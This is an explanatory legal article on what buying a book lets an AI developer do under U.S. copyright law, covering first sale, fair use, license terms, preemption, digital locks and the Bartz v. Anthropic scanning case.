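# What Buying a Book Allows an AI Developer to Copy, Train On, Publish and Keep

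## What a book's buyer owns and what the copyright owner keeps

Copyright is a set of exclusive rights that the law gives the author of an original work, such as a novel, a song or a photograph. Authors can sell those rights or permit others to use them, and most novelists pass some of them to a publisher. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, gets its abilities from training, in which software runs enormous quantities of text through the model and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. Books are among the best text for training, and most books of the last several decades are still in copyright, so these rights now matter a great deal to companies that develop artificial intelligence. One way for those companies to get books is to buy them.

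Suppose a developer buys one paperback novel, still in copyright, from a secondhand shop. It scans the pages, converts the images to text, and trains a language model on that text along with a great deal of other writing. It then releases the model to the public, together with a table of how often each word occurs in the novel, and keeps every file indefinitely. Only the number of books is unrealistic. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Anthropic, the maker of Claude, bought millions of print books, many of them used, and had contractors scan them. The novelist gets none of the money the developer pays the shop, because the copyright owner's control over sales of that paperback ended when the publisher first sold it.

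### The paperback and the novel

Under section 202 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, the federal copyright statute, owning a copyright is distinct from owning any object that embodies the work, even the original manuscript. A transfer of the object "does not of itself convey any rights in the copyrighted work". Courts used to generally presume that an artist who sold a painting had also sold the reproduction rights, unless the artist had specifically reserved them, as in the New York case *Pushman v. New York Graphic Society* (1942). The House committee that reported the 1976 copyright bill explained that the bill reversed this presumption, so copyright now passes with the sale of an object only if there is a specific written conveyance. A bookshop receipt does not meet this requirement, and the shop had no copyright to convey.

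In its notes to section 102 of the U.S. Code, the committee classed a "book" as one kind of copy, not as a work of authorship. The author writes a literary work, which can exist in many copies, and the committee's examples included periodicals, microfilm, tape recordings and computer punch cards. The developer in the example therefore owns one copy of the novel but no part of the literary work.

Several people may own the rights that the book's buyer doesn't get. Each exclusive right can be sold separately, and the statute defines "copyright owner" separately for each one. A novelist may have sold print rights to one company and film rights to another. A developer that wanted permission to train on the book would have to find out who holds the right to reproduce it for that purpose, and a publishing contract signed decades ago may not make that clear.

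### What the copyright owner keeps

Section 106 of the U.S. Code gives the copyright owner the exclusive right to do or authorize five things: reproduce the work in copies; prepare derivative works based on it; distribute copies to the public by sale, rental, lease or lending; perform the work publicly; and display it publicly. A sixth right, over digital audio transmission, applies only to sound recordings.

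The copyright owner's exclusive rights do not cover owning a book, reading it, learning from it, underlining it, memorizing it or counting its words. A clerk could compile the developer's frequency table by hand from the paperback without exercising any of those rights. This is the best argument for the view that a buyer may do any kind of analysis on a purchased book. But a computer can process the novel only after someone has made a digital copy of it, and making copies is the first of the exclusive rights listed.

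Keeping the scan in-house does not help the developer, because the exclusive rights are independent of one another. The House committee gave the example of a printer who infringes the reproduction right by making copies without selling them, and a retailer who infringes the distribution right by selling copies without having printed them. The copying also does not have to be complete or exact. The committee wrote that a person infringes by reproducing "any substantial part" of a work, whether by duplication or imitation.

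A derivative work is a new version of an existing one, such as a translation, a dramatization or an abridgment. The right over derivative works is broader than the reproduction right in one respect, because an improvised stage performance of a novel could infringe it even if nobody writes anything down. But the committee thought that a new work must incorporate some portion of the old one to infringe. A detailed commentary on a novel or a piece of music inspired by it would not normally do so.

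### What counts as a copy

Under section 101 of title 17 of the U.S. Code, a copy is a physical object that holds a work in fixed form, whatever technology put it there, if people can perceive, reproduce or communicate the work from it, either directly or by using a machine. "Fixed" means stable enough to last "for a period of more than transitory duration". Strictly, the copy is the disk and not the file on it, but in practice lawyers and judges call the file a copy.

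Most of what the developer makes clearly fits this definition. A scan on a hard drive is a copy because anyone who opens the file can read the text on a screen. The cleaned-up text that the developer extracts from the scan is also a copy, as is any duplicate it places in a training set. Before training, software breaks the text into short pieces and replaces each piece with a number. The result is still a copy, because a simple lookup turns the numbers back into words, and the statutory definition of "literary works" includes works expressed in "numbers, or other verbal or numerical symbols".

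Two cases are harder. The first is the small portions of text that pass through a computer's working memory during training and then disappear. The House committee wrote in its notes to section 102 that fixation would exclude reproductions "captured momentarily in the 'memory' of a computer". The statute gives no number of seconds, so what counts as momentary is open to dispute, but the exclusion rarely helps a developer much, because the training files stay on disk for far longer. The second case is the weights of the finished model. They are certainly stable, but whether they are a copy of the novel depends on whether anyone can recover the novel, or a substantial part of it, from them with the aid of a machine, which has to be tested by experiment.

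Congress knew in 1976 that computers could store books, but it put off deciding how the law should treat this. The committee noted that the bill was not intended to change existing law on the use of copyrighted works in computer systems. Section 117, which originally preserved that law, now deals with computer programs. No provision of the current statute specifically covers a company that feeds novels to a computer, so the general rules apply.

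### What the first-sale doctrine gives the buyer

The buyer's main privilege is the first-sale doctrine in section 109(a) of the Copyright Act, which lets the owner of a particular copy "lawfully made under this title" sell or otherwise dispose of it without the copyright owner's authority. The House committee explained that once a copy of a book is sold outright, copyright no longer controls its resale price or later disposition. The committee added that a library may lend a copy it owns on any terms it chooses, and that an owner may destroy a copy. The Supreme Court had already ruled in *Bobbs-Merrill v. Straus* (1908) that copyright did not give a publisher control over resale prices. A seller can still set conditions by contract, but if the buyer breaks them, the seller's claim is for breach of contract, not copyright infringement.

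The doctrine limits only the rights that section 109 identifies by number. Section 109(a) opens "Notwithstanding the provisions of section 106(3)", which is the distribution right. Section 109(c) does the same for section 106(5), the display right, so an owner may show a copy to people who are present where the copy is. To let arcade operators run coin-operated video games in public, Congress added a clause, since lapsed, that named the performance and display rights. No clause of section 109 lifts section 106(1), the reproduction right, or section 106(2), the right over derivative works. The committee concluded in its notes that the owner of a physical copy cannot reproduce the work without the copyright owner's consent.

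The privilege also applies only to a particular physical copy. The developer may resell the paperback, but a scan of it is a different copy, which the bookshop did not sell. The developer may also be able to sell the hard drive that holds the scan. The committee explained that a copy can be "lawfully made" without the copyright owner's permission, as when someone presses a record under a compulsory license. If fair use makes the scan lawful, then on a literal reading the developer owns a lawfully made copy and may dispose of the drive. The privilege would not cover sending the file over a network, because that leaves the original drive where it was and creates a new copy at the other end, which is reproduction again. And a court that excused the scan because it stayed in-house might well rule differently on a scan made for sale.

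For a similar reason, the display privilege does not cover posting the scanned pages online. It covers only viewers "present at the place where the copy is located", and the committee named transmission by a computer system to members of the public elsewhere as an infringement, unless fair use or another exception applies.

Section 109(d) limits these privileges to people who own their copy, which excludes borrowers and renters, so it matters whether a transaction is really a sale. The committee also wanted the defendant to prove that a disputed copy was lawfully made or acquired, since the defendant knows where it came from. A company that buys books in bulk therefore has good reason to keep its invoices.

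Some legal scholars make a respectable argument that this view of the buyer's rights is too narrow. The first-sale doctrine developed when selling and lending were nearly everything that a copyright owner could object to a book's owner doing. With digital material, ordinary use and transfer both involve copying, so a rule that covers only distribution gives the owner of a file much less than it gives the owner of a paperback. These scholars therefore treat section 109 as one expression of a wider principle, under which a sale also limits the copyright owner's other rights over that copy. Most courts have kept to the narrower rule. Even the wider principle would not easily extend from the copying that a buyer needs to use or resell a purchase to the copying that a developer needs to build a new product.

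### What nobody owns

Some of what is in the novel is free to everyone, buyer or not. Under section 102(b) of the U.S. Code, copyright does not extend to "any idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery". It does not cover facts either. The Ninth Circuit's *17.4 Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression*, a model jury instruction for the federal courts of California and other western states, explains that only the expression of an idea or fact can be copyrighted, and that the names and addresses in a telephone directory cannot be.

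The directory comes from the leading case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co.* (1991). Rural, a telephone utility in northwest Kansas, published a directory because a state regulation required it to. Feist wanted the listings for a larger directory covering eleven service areas. Rural refused to license them, and Feist took them anyway, altering many but leaving several identical to Rural's. Rural argued that Feist should have gathered the information itself. Feist replied that this was economically impractical and also unnecessary, because copyright did not cover what it had copied. Two lower courts sided with Rural, but the Supreme Court reversed.

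The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that facts "do not owe their origin to an act of authorship". Someone who compiles facts may have copyright in an original selection or arrangement of them, but that copyright doesn't cover the facts themselves, no matter how much work went into collecting them.

This rule protects the developer's frequency table. The number of times the word "harbor" occurs in the novel, say 212, is a fact about the novel. The novelist chose every word, but nobody could reconstruct a sentence of the book from the totals. The same rule protects a model that has learned how a locked-room mystery works, since that is a method of storytelling. The events of the story need more care, because the author made them up. A death in a novel is much less obviously a "fact" than a subscriber's telephone number.

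*Feist* helps a developer less with the scan than with the table computed from it. Under the decision, copyright doesn't protect the facts in a book, but the scan also copies every sentence in order. Section 102(b) gives the developer a good answer to a complaint about the table, but the developer still needs a different answer to a complaint about the scan.

### Fair use

That answer is usually fair use. Under section 107 of the U.S. Code, a fair use of a work does not infringe copyright. The section mentions purposes "such as" teaching, research, criticism and news reporting. The phrase "such as" makes the purposes examples, so a new purpose can qualify and a listed one does not qualify automatically. Courts have to consider four factors:

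1. what the use is for and what it is like, including whether it is commercial or serves nonprofit education;
2. what kind of work it is, for example fact or fiction;
3. how much of the work the user took, and how important that part is to the whole;
4. what the use does to the work's value or to the sales it has or might have.

The statute does not specify how much weight each fair use factor carries or how many must favor the user. The House committee called fair use "an equitable rule of reason" that could not be generally defined, and it left each case to be decided on its own facts. It also declined to freeze the doctrine, "especially during a period of rapid technological change". The commercial use, the fictional work and the complete scan all appear to weigh against the developer, but they do not decide the case. The committee noted that a commercial purpose is relevant but not conclusive,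 and much depends on what the copying is for and whether it reduces the copyright owner's sales. Because fair use is assessed for each particular use, a court can also reach different results for the scan, the training and a file that the developer keeps afterward.

### A license, a statutory limit and a defense

The rule that lets a buyer resell a book doesn't by itself allow the buyer to copy it for AI training. But copying without a license is not necessarily infringement, because the copyright statute permits some uses without one. People often miss these distinctions when they argue about AI training as though there were only one kind of permission.

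A license comes from the copyright owner, and its scope is whatever the two sides agree to. For example, it might cover one model for three years and forbid release of the weights. Under section 101, an exclusive license counts as a transfer of copyright ownership and a nonexclusive one does not, so a developer with nonexclusive permission to train owns no part of the copyright. The paperback in the example came with no license, because neither the shop nor the developer ever dealt with the copyright owner.

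Congress has set some limits on copyright by statute, with conditions fixed in advance, and the first-sale doctrine is one of them. Section 108 of the Copyright Act contains another. Unlike first sale, it limits the reproduction right, but only for libraries and archives. A library may make up to three copies to replace one that is, for example, lost or in an obsolete format, if it has first made a reasonable effort to find an unused replacement at a fair price. It may not make a digital replacement available to the public outside its premises. Libraries would not need this provision if owning a book carried the right to copy it.

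Fair use is a defense, so once the copyright owner shows that the developer copied the novel, the developer must justify the copying. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California put that burden on Anthropic in 2025. The statute's wording gives some support to those who prefer to call fair use a right, since a fair use "is not an infringement" and section 107 has the same heading, "Limitations on exclusive rights", as the first-sale rule. In practice, a buyer knows at the time of purchase that reselling the paperback is lawful, while a developer that relies on fair use learns for certain only when a court has weighed the four factors, possibly years after it trained the model.

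The table applies these rules to the running example.

| Step | Exclusive right involved | Does the purchase alone cover it? | What else the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resell the paperback | Distribution, § 106(3) | Yes, under § 109(a) | Proof that the copy was lawfully made or acquired, if anyone disputes it |
| Scan it | Reproduction, § 106(1) | No | A license or fair use |
| Train a model on the text | Reproduction, for the training copies and possibly for the weights | No | A license or fair use |
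| Publish the word-frequency table | None, because word counts are facts | No purchase needed | Nothing for the table itself; a license or fair use for the scan behind it |
| Publish the model | Reproduction, distribution and possibly derivative works, § 106(1)–(3), if the weights contain the novel's expression | No | Nothing for the release if they contain none of it; otherwise a license or fair use |
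| Keep the paperback | None | Yes | Nothing |
| Keep the files | None for storage as such; reproduction for making each file and each backup | No | A license or fair use that extends to copies kept for later |

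## Checking which license terms bind the buyer

The secondhand paperback came without a license, but many publishers now print conditions in their books, and e-book stores nearly always attach them. A condition can bind the developer if the developer agreed to it, or if it limits the permission under which the developer holds the copy. Neither is usually true of a condition printed in a book bought outright.

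### A price notice in a novel

In 1904 the Bobbs-Merrill Company published the novel *The Castaway* with a notice just below the copyright line. The notice set the retail price at one dollar and stated that no dealer was licensed to sell the book for less, and that the publisher would treat a cheaper sale as copyright infringement. R. H. Macy & Company, the New York department store, sold it for 89 cents. Macy's had bought nine-tenths of its copies at wholesale, about 40 percent below the retail price, and the rest at retail. Both Macy's and the wholesalers knew about the notice when they bought the books.

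In *Bobbs-Merrill v. Straus* (1908), a publisher tried to control the price at which Macy's resold its book. The publisher claimed no contract with Macy's and relied only on copyright, which at the time gave it the sole right of "vending" the book. It argued that it could give up part of this right by selling copies and keep the rest, including control over later prices. The US Supreme Court rejected this argument because the publisher had already used its right to vend when it sold the copies at a price that satisfied it. The statute did not let the publisher use a printed notice to limit what later buyers could charge if they had no contract with it.

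The justices did not rule out other restrictions. They noted that there was "no claim in this case of contract limitation, nor license agreement", and said that a buyer may resell a book but may not publish a new edition of it. The ruling therefore protects someone who resells a book in defiance of a notice, but does not give permission to copy it.

### "No AI training" notices

In 2024 Penguin Random House, the largest trade publisher, added a sentence to its copyright pages forbidding use of the book "for the purpose of training artificial intelligence technologies or systems". According to The Bookseller's *Penguin Random House underscores copyright protection in AI rebuff*, the sentence goes into new titles and reprints in all its markets. The Authors Guild's *Practical Tips for Authors to Protect Their Works from AI Use* (2023) includes a similar notice for self-published writers.

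For *Don't train your model on my novel*, Brown, Lamb and Byl checked how common such notices had become. Around the turn of 2025, they read the copyright pages of books published since January 2024 on Amazon Canada's bestseller lists in fifteen genres. They found a ban on AI training in 29 of 187 bestsellers, or about 15 percent, with almost no difference between traditional publishers and self-published authors. The wording varied. One romance novelist wrote that no AI had gone into the book and that nobody may use it to train AI. Another declared that unauthorized training "is illegal and a violation of US copyright law", which no court had held as a general rule. A secondhand novel from the 1990s will have no such notice.

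A publisher asks for less with an AI notice than Bobbs-Merrill did with its price notice. Bobbs-Merrill tried to revive a right it had used up by selling the book, whereas the copyright owner keeps the reproduction right after a paperback is sold. The AI notice therefore adds very little. If training on the novel requires permission, the statute already forbids training without it. If the training is fair use, the developer doesn't need permission, and the publisher cannot remove that defense by announcing a refusal. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), a rap group had asked to parody a song, been turned down and recorded the parody anyway. The Supreme Court wrote that the refusal did not count against the group, because a fair use needs no permission.

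The notice also doesn't make a contract with the secondhand buyer, who never dealt with the publisher and may not have opened the book before paying for it. Some notices go further than copyright and forbid anyone to summarize the book or run any "automated analysis" on it. Where they cover word counts or a summary of the ideas in new words, the publisher is trying to create a right by printing a notice, which the Court refused to allow in 1908.

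Brown and colleagues conclude that the notices probably have no more legal effect than an ordinary copyright line. That seems right as to whether training is lawful, but the notices have other uses. They make it hard for a developer to argue that the author silently consented. If a court finds infringement, the publisher can offer the notice as evidence that the developer knew of its objection, which may help show that the infringement was willful and so raise the damages. The developer can reply that knowing about an objection is different from knowing that the copying is unlawful, particularly while courts disagree about fair use. A notice that reserves the right to license a book for training also weakly supports a claim that the owner means to sell such licenses.

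The Penguin Random House notice also invokes a European Union rule that lets copyright owners opt out of data mining. This is probably the notice's main legal purpose. Matthew Sag, a copyright scholar at Emory University, told Gizmodo in *Penguin Adds a Do-Not-Scrape-for-AI Page to Its Books* that the language seemed aimed at the European market, but that American developers could respect it too, "so long as it is a signal they can process at scale". A developer that scans whole books can process the notice easily, because the scan includes the copyright page and a text search will find the sentence. The Authors Guild told its members that AI companies will observe opt-outs "when pressed", but Brown and colleagues answered that the companies generally have not.

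### When a purchase is really a license

*Bobbs-Merrill* concerned books that the publisher had sold. Software companies avoided that ruling by declaring that they only license copies and never sell them, an approach that succeeded in the Ninth Circuit's *Vernor v. Autodesk, Inc.* (2010).

Autodesk makes AutoCAD, a design program for architects and engineers. In 1999 it supplied ten copies of one version, on CD-ROM, to an architecture firm. The firm later upgraded for $495 per copy, instead of paying $3,750 for each new license, on the condition that it destroy the old discs. But it sold some of them at an office sale to Timothy Vernor, who made his living selling goods on eBay. Vernor never installed the program or accepted Autodesk's terms. After Autodesk repeatedly had his listings taken down, he asked a court to declare that the first-sale doctrine protected him.

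The trial court agreed with Vernor because Autodesk let its customers keep the discs forever. The appeals court reversed. It held that a software user is a licensee, not an owner, if the copyright owner specifies that it is granting a license, significantly restricts transfer of the copy, and imposes notable restrictions on use. Autodesk did all three. The architecture firm therefore never owned its discs and could not pass ownership to Vernor, so his sales infringed the distribution right even though he had not agreed to the license.

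This is a harsh result for a secondhand buyer. Neither Macy's nor Vernor had promised the seller anything, but Macy's could ignore a restriction it knew about, while Vernor was bound because of a license agreement that somebody else had accepted. Vernor argued that buyers would have to trace the history of everything they bought, and the American Library Association warned that book publishers might copy the practice. The Ninth Circuit called these serious arguments but considered itself bound by its earlier decisions, and suggested that Congress could change the law.

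Publishers would have trouble doing the same with paper books, even if they printed "licensed, not sold" on every cover. A few months after *Vernor*, the same appeals court decided *UMG Recordings v. Augusto* (2011), about promotional CDs that a record company mailed to music critics and radio stations. Labels on the discs said they were licensed for personal use and barred resale. The court held that the recipients owned the discs, because they had never agreed to the terms and the company kept no control over the discs after mailing them. An ordinary trade paperback is much more like those CDs than it is like AutoCAD, which came with serial numbers and activation codes.

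An e-book looks more like AutoCAD. Under Amazon's Kindle Store terms, Kindle books are "licensed, not sold". The customer may read a book any number of times, but only through Kindle software or devices and only for personal, noncommercial use. The customer may not resell the book or defeat its copy protection. These terms meet each part of the *Vernor* test, although the court wrote the test for software. A decent counterargument is that the copyright statute defines a copy as a physical object, and the buyer of a download owns the disk that stores the file, whereas Autodesk supplied the AutoCAD disc and kept title to it.

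Ownership matters less to an AI developer than this dispute suggests, because even an owner needs fair use or permission to put the text in a training set. The terms the developer has accepted matter more, and one of them prohibits commercial use of the book.

### Promises the buyer accepted

Courts generally enforce such promises even if the customer never read them. The leading case is the Seventh Circuit's *ProCD, Inc. v. Zeidenberg* (1996). ProCD had spent more than $10 million combining over 3,000 telephone directories into a searchable database. It sold a consumer version for about $150 and charged commercial customers more. The license in each consumer box limited the product to noncommercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the consumer version at a shop in Wisconsin, formed a company and resold the listings online for less than ProCD charged businesses.

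Zeidenberg argued that he could not have agreed to terms sealed inside a box. The court replied that people often pay first and see the details later, as with insurance policies and airline tickets. The box had a notice that the software came with a license, which appeared on screen whenever the program ran. Zeidenberg could not continue without accepting the license, and he could have returned the package for a refund. The court therefore held that he accepted the contract by using the software.

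This would be hard to repeat with a page in a paperback. A reader can use the whole book without seeing the copyright page or clicking to accept anything, and most bookshops would not expect a request for a refund based on what is printed there. Website terms often have the same problem. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a customer to terms that the bookseller had only linked at the bottom of its pages, because he had no actual notice of them and the site did not ask him to agree. A store that makes each customer open an account and accept its terms before buying is in a much stronger position to enforce them.

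In *ProCD*, the court also enforced a license covering telephone listings that it assumed copyright did not protect, since *Feist* had left such listings free for anyone to copy. By the same reasoning, a store's terms could forbid a customer to compile and publish a table of word frequencies from an e-book. A customer who did so anyway would break the contract without infringing copyright. The court noted that someone who found ProCD's discs on the street would not have been bound by the license.

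### Breach of contract and infringement

A developer that trains on a store's e-book may therefore face separate claims for breach of contract and copyright infringement. Fair use is a defense only to the infringement claim, so it doesn't excuse a developer for breaking terms it agreed to.

Breach of contract and copyright infringement also carry different remedies. State contract law normally compensates the injured side for its loss from the breach. For a single e-book, that might be the price of a commercial license, if anyone can show what that price would have been. The store may also close the buyer's account. Under section 504 of the Copyright Act, the owner of a work registered in time can instead claim statutory damages without proving any loss. These are normally between $750 and $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. For 100,000 such books, the normal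 minimum is $75 million. A court can also order the infringer to stop and to destroy its copies.

A buyer who breaches a license infringes copyright only by going outside the license's limits and doing something that copyright reserves to the owner, such as copying. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010), players of the online game *World of Warcraft* had broken the game's terms by using a program that played for them. The Ninth Circuit held that this was a breach of contract but not infringement, because the ban on such programs had nothing to do with copying or any other exclusive right. Similarly, reading a Kindle novel for paid work breaks the noncommercial term without infringing copyright. Extracting the novel's text into a training set breaks the same term and also makes a copy that the license doesn't cover. The developer would then need fair use to answer the copyright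 claim and a separate defense to the contract claim.

### Books supplied for a limited purpose

In *Hachette Book Group, Inc. v. Google LLC*, a pending case filed in New York on July 10, 2026, three publishers (Hachette, Cengage and Elsevier) and the novelist Scott Turow accuse Google of training its Gemini models on works it received for other services. They allege that publishers and authors supplied books for search in Google Books, e-books for sale in Google's Play Books store, and journal articles for indexing in Google Scholar. They say none of this included permission to train AI.

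The plaintiffs quote internal documents in which Google staff allegedly called training on publishers' Play Books files "highly problematic" and estimated potential fines at tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. Another document listed "Restrictive licenses for certain partner Books content" among the issues. The word "certain" may matter because it suggests the contracts differed. The plaintiffs also quote Gemini's lead engineer as saying that "we don't do deals for data we already have or already possess". If the quotation is accurate, it confuses having a copy with having permission to make more. The plaintiffs chose these extracts, and no court has yet tested them.

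Cader (2026) goes too far in writing, in *Publishers File Novel, Winnable AI Suit*, that the suit stands on "undisputable legal ground if supported by the facts". If the allegations are true, the publishers' limited-purpose argument prevents Google from relying on a license, and Google cannot claim to have bought the books either. But it may still plead fair use, its most important possible defense. In 2015, the Second Circuit ruled that Google made fair use of library books when it scanned them without permission to provide search and short excerpts. The publishers answer that the ruling covered only that purpose.

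The running example is simpler because the shop doesn't supply the paperback for a particular use. The developer therefore isn't given a limited permission that it could exceed, and it relies on fair use alone.

### When federal law displaces the contract

The publishers suing Google accuse it of infringing the reproduction right and of removing copyright information from their works. They describe agreements with limited purposes but do not claim breach of contract. They may have left that claim out because contracts differ from publisher to publisher, which makes them awkward in a class action, or because a New York court might have dismissed it.

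Section 301 of the Copyright Act preempts, or displaces, state-law rights "equivalent to any of the exclusive rights" that federal copyright grants. Contract law is state law, so section 301 may preempt some license terms. Courts first ask whether the material is of a kind that copyright covers, as a novel is. They then ask whether the right the plaintiff asserts is equivalent to a right under copyright. Courts disagree on this second question.

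In *ProCD*, the Seventh Circuit thought that federal copyright law usually doesn't override license terms. It reasoned that a contract restrains only the people who agreed to it, and strangers "may do as they please", whereas copyright restrains everyone. The judges gave the example of a customer who rents a videotape and promises to return it in two days. Copyright law doesn't excuse the customer from that promise. The court declined to hold that every contract survives preemption, but saw no problem with an ordinary license between two parties. The Federal Circuit went further in *Bowers v. Baystate Technologies* (2003), enforcing a ban on taking software apart to study it, even though copyright law might have treated this as fair use.

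The Second Circuit reached the opposite result in *ML Genius Holdings LLC v. Google LLC* (2022). Genius runs a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, and its terms barred visitors from copying the transcriptions for commercial purposes. It accused Google of showing its transcriptions in search results, and accused LyricFind, which licenses lyrics, of taking them. Insurance Journal's *Supreme Court Rejects Lawsuit Accusing Google of Stealing Millions of Song Lyrics* (2023) reports that Genius had hidden a code spelling "red-handed" in the lyrics to prove the copying. Google denied crawling websites for lyrics. Songwriters and music publishers own the lyrics, so Genius could not sue for infringement and instead sued for breach of its terms and unfair competition.

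The judges held that copyright law preempted both claims. According to Justia's *Second Circuit Court of Appeals Upholds Verdict for Google*, they found the claims no different in kind from a complaint about unauthorized copying, which copyright already covers. Google's alleged agreement to the terms did not change that. The decision was a summary order, which does not bind later panels of the same court, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023. The disagreement between the appeals courts therefore remains.

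A third approach comes from *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), in the federal trial court in San Francisco. Bright Data collects public web pages and sells the data. X, formerly Twitter, accused it of breaking terms that forbid scraping. Judge William Alsup, who wrote the fair use order in the Anthropic case a year later, dismissed the claims about copying and selling posts. He relied on conflict preemption, which displaces state law that obstructs a federal statute's purposes. X's users own their posts and give X only a nonexclusive license. If X could use its terms to block others from copying the posts or charge them for copying, it would in effect have a private copyright in material it did not own, with no room for fair use.

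The *ProCD* position is strongest when people can get the same material elsewhere. ProCD's customers gave up the right to resell its listings, but anyone could still copy the telephone books. If nobody can get the material without accepting the terms, the contract works much like a right against everyone, and the case for preemption is at its strongest. The *ProCD* position is therefore stronger for a novel in print, because a developer that dislikes an e-book store's terms can buy the paperback and not be bound by them. If a novel exists only as a licensed e-book, the developer has no such alternative.

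A publisher also differs from Genius and X because it owns the right it wants to protect, or holds an exclusive license to it. Judge Alsup's concern about private copyrights over other people's work therefore doesn't apply, but his concern about fair use does. If the developer's training is infringement, the publisher hardly needs a contract claim. The contract becomes important when the developer wins on fair use, because breach of contract may then be the publisher's only remaining claim. That is also when a court has the most reason to ask whether enforcing the contract would undermine the federal fair use defense.

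A term's wording also affects whether copyright law preempts it. A bare promise not to copy a book for AI training closely resembles the reproduction right and would probably be preempted under the reasoning in *ML Genius*. Promises to pay a fee, keep a file confidential or delete it when a training license expires impose duties that copyright does not. The Second Circuit itself held in *Forest Park Pictures v. Universal Television Network* (2012) that a promise to pay for an idea survived preemption.

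### Digital locks

Most e-books sold by stores are encrypted, and the encryption has its own legal protection. Section 1201 of the copyright statute, added by the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, forbids anyone to circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. The statute lists decrypting a file without the copyright owner's authority as an example of circumvention. A developer that strips the encryption from an e-book to get the plain text can break this rule even if it paid for the book.

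A developer may break the rule against circumvention even if everything it does with the text afterward is fair use. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), about a program for decrypting DVDs, the Second Circuit reasoned that fair use does not guarantee access to a work in the user's preferred format. The Ninth Circuit held in *MDY* that a plaintiff does not have to connect the circumvention to any infringement, though it left open whether fair use might be a defense. The Federal Circuit had required that connection in *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), a dispute over garage door openers. A developer would much prefer the *Chamberlain* requirement, but the Federal Circuit hears copyright claims only in unusual cases, mainly those that also involve patents.

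Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions to the ban on circumvention. One, adopted in 2021 and renewed in 2024, lets researchers at nonprofit colleges and universities decrypt lawfully acquired e-books for text and data mining, subject to security requirements. It covers scholarly research and teaching, so a company building a commercial model cannot use it. Statutory damages for circumvention range from $200 to $2,500 per act. If a court counted decrypting each of 100,000 e-books as a separate act, the total would be between $20 million and $250 million, on top of any damages for infringement.

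The developer can cut the binding off a printed novel and scan every page without circumventing any encryption. This gives print a considerable legal advantage over an encrypted e-book, though the e-book file would be easier to use. Some publishers sell e-books without encryption, and section 1201 does not prohibit copying those, but the store's terms still apply.

Plaintiffs have begun to combine claims about digital locks with claims about terms of service. *News publishers launch copyright suit against AI company Anthropic in Ontario* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Postmedia, Torstar, The Globe and Mail and The Canadian Press, which Karadeglija writes for, sued Anthropic on October 6. The news companies say that Anthropic copied articles from their websites to develop Claude and still copies them when users ask questions. They claim infringement, breach of the websites' terms of service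 and circumvention of measures that restrict copying. Anthropic had not responded to a request for comment, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

Pleading all three claims means that if a court excuses the copying, the publishers can still argue that Anthropic breached their terms or bypassed a lock. To enforce the terms, they will have to show that a company agreed to a contract when its software visited a web page. To win on the locks, they will have to show that a measure kept the software out until somebody got around it. JD Supra's *Canadian News Outlets Seek What Could Amount to Billions From OpenAI* describes an earlier suit with the same combination of claims, in which the alleged safeguards included paywalls, subscriptions and copyright disclaimers. A paywall can be a lock, but a disclaimer that any visitor can scroll past is closer to the notice in *The Castaway*.

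Section 301 doesn't apply in an Ontario court, so the Canadian case will not settle how American courts treat website terms. The plaintiffs in the suit against Google also allege copying from behind paywalls, including from the subscription library Scribd, but they brought no claim under section 1201.

### Four copies of one novel

If the developer can get the same novel in four ways, it should check for each one whether it would own the copy, what terms it would have to agree to, and whether the copy has a digital lock.

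- A new paperback from a shop. The developer owns it, and a "no AI training" notice inside does not make a contract. There is no lock. Scanning and training depend on fair use, with the notice as possible evidence that the developer knew of the publisher's objection. If the developer instead orders in bulk from the publisher and signs a purchase agreement that forbids training, it has made a promise that a court may enforce.

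- A used paperback. The legal position is the same, and the developer is even further from any contract with the publisher. An older printing probably has no notice. The developer should keep the receipt and avoid copies that someone may have stolen or that were only on loan.

- An e-book from a store. The developer is probably a licensee and has accepted the store's terms, which are likely to rule out commercial use whether or not they mention AI. Fair use may answer an infringement claim, but the contract claim then depends on which court hears it. If the file is encrypted, removing the encryption risks separate liability under section 1201. Buying the paperback avoids both problems.

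- A library loan. The developer owns nothing, so it cannot resell the book, and cutting off the binding would destroy the library's property. A careful scan of a borrowed print copy still raises the fair use question, along with whatever the developer promised when it got a library card. A borrowed e-book is the worst choice of the four, because it usually comes with a platform's license terms and with encryption that ends access on the due date, and the developer would have to break that encryption to keep the text.

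## Scanning the book and keeping the file

A developer that buys the used paperback owns the book and has made no promises to anyone, but the purchase alone does not permit its next step, copying every page. The main American ruling on that step is *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which a federal judge held in June 2025 that a company could scan print books it had bought and keep the files in place of the paper copies.

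### How Anthropic got its books

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two nonfiction writers, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in August 2024. Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on Anthropic's fair use defense before trial. Anthropic had asked for the early ruling, so he had to resolve doubts about the evidence in the writers' favor.

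Anthropic began with pirated books. In early 2021 one of its founders, Ben Mann, downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books he knew were pirated. That June he took at least five million copies from the pirate site Library Genesis, and in July 2022 the company took at least two million from another, the Pirate Library Mirror. The total came to more than seven million copies, many of them duplicates, including five copies of Bartz's novel *The Herd*. Anthropic could have bought the books, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog".

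Anthropic later grew wary of training on pirated books "for legal reasons", but it kept them. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to get "all the books in the world" with as little slog as possible. Turvey sent an email or two to major publishers about licensing books for training, then let the conversations lapse. Judge Alsup thought he might have reached agreements if he had persisted, since another large technology company soon signed a licensing agreement with a major publisher.

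Turvey's team wrote to book distributors and retailers instead. Anthropic spent many millions of dollars on millions of print books, often second-hand. Its contractors cut off the bindings, trimmed the pages to size, scanned them and threw the paper away, a process called destructive scanning. Each book became a PDF with page images and searchable text. All three plaintiffs had books in these shipments, so Anthropic had both pirated and purchased copies of some titles.

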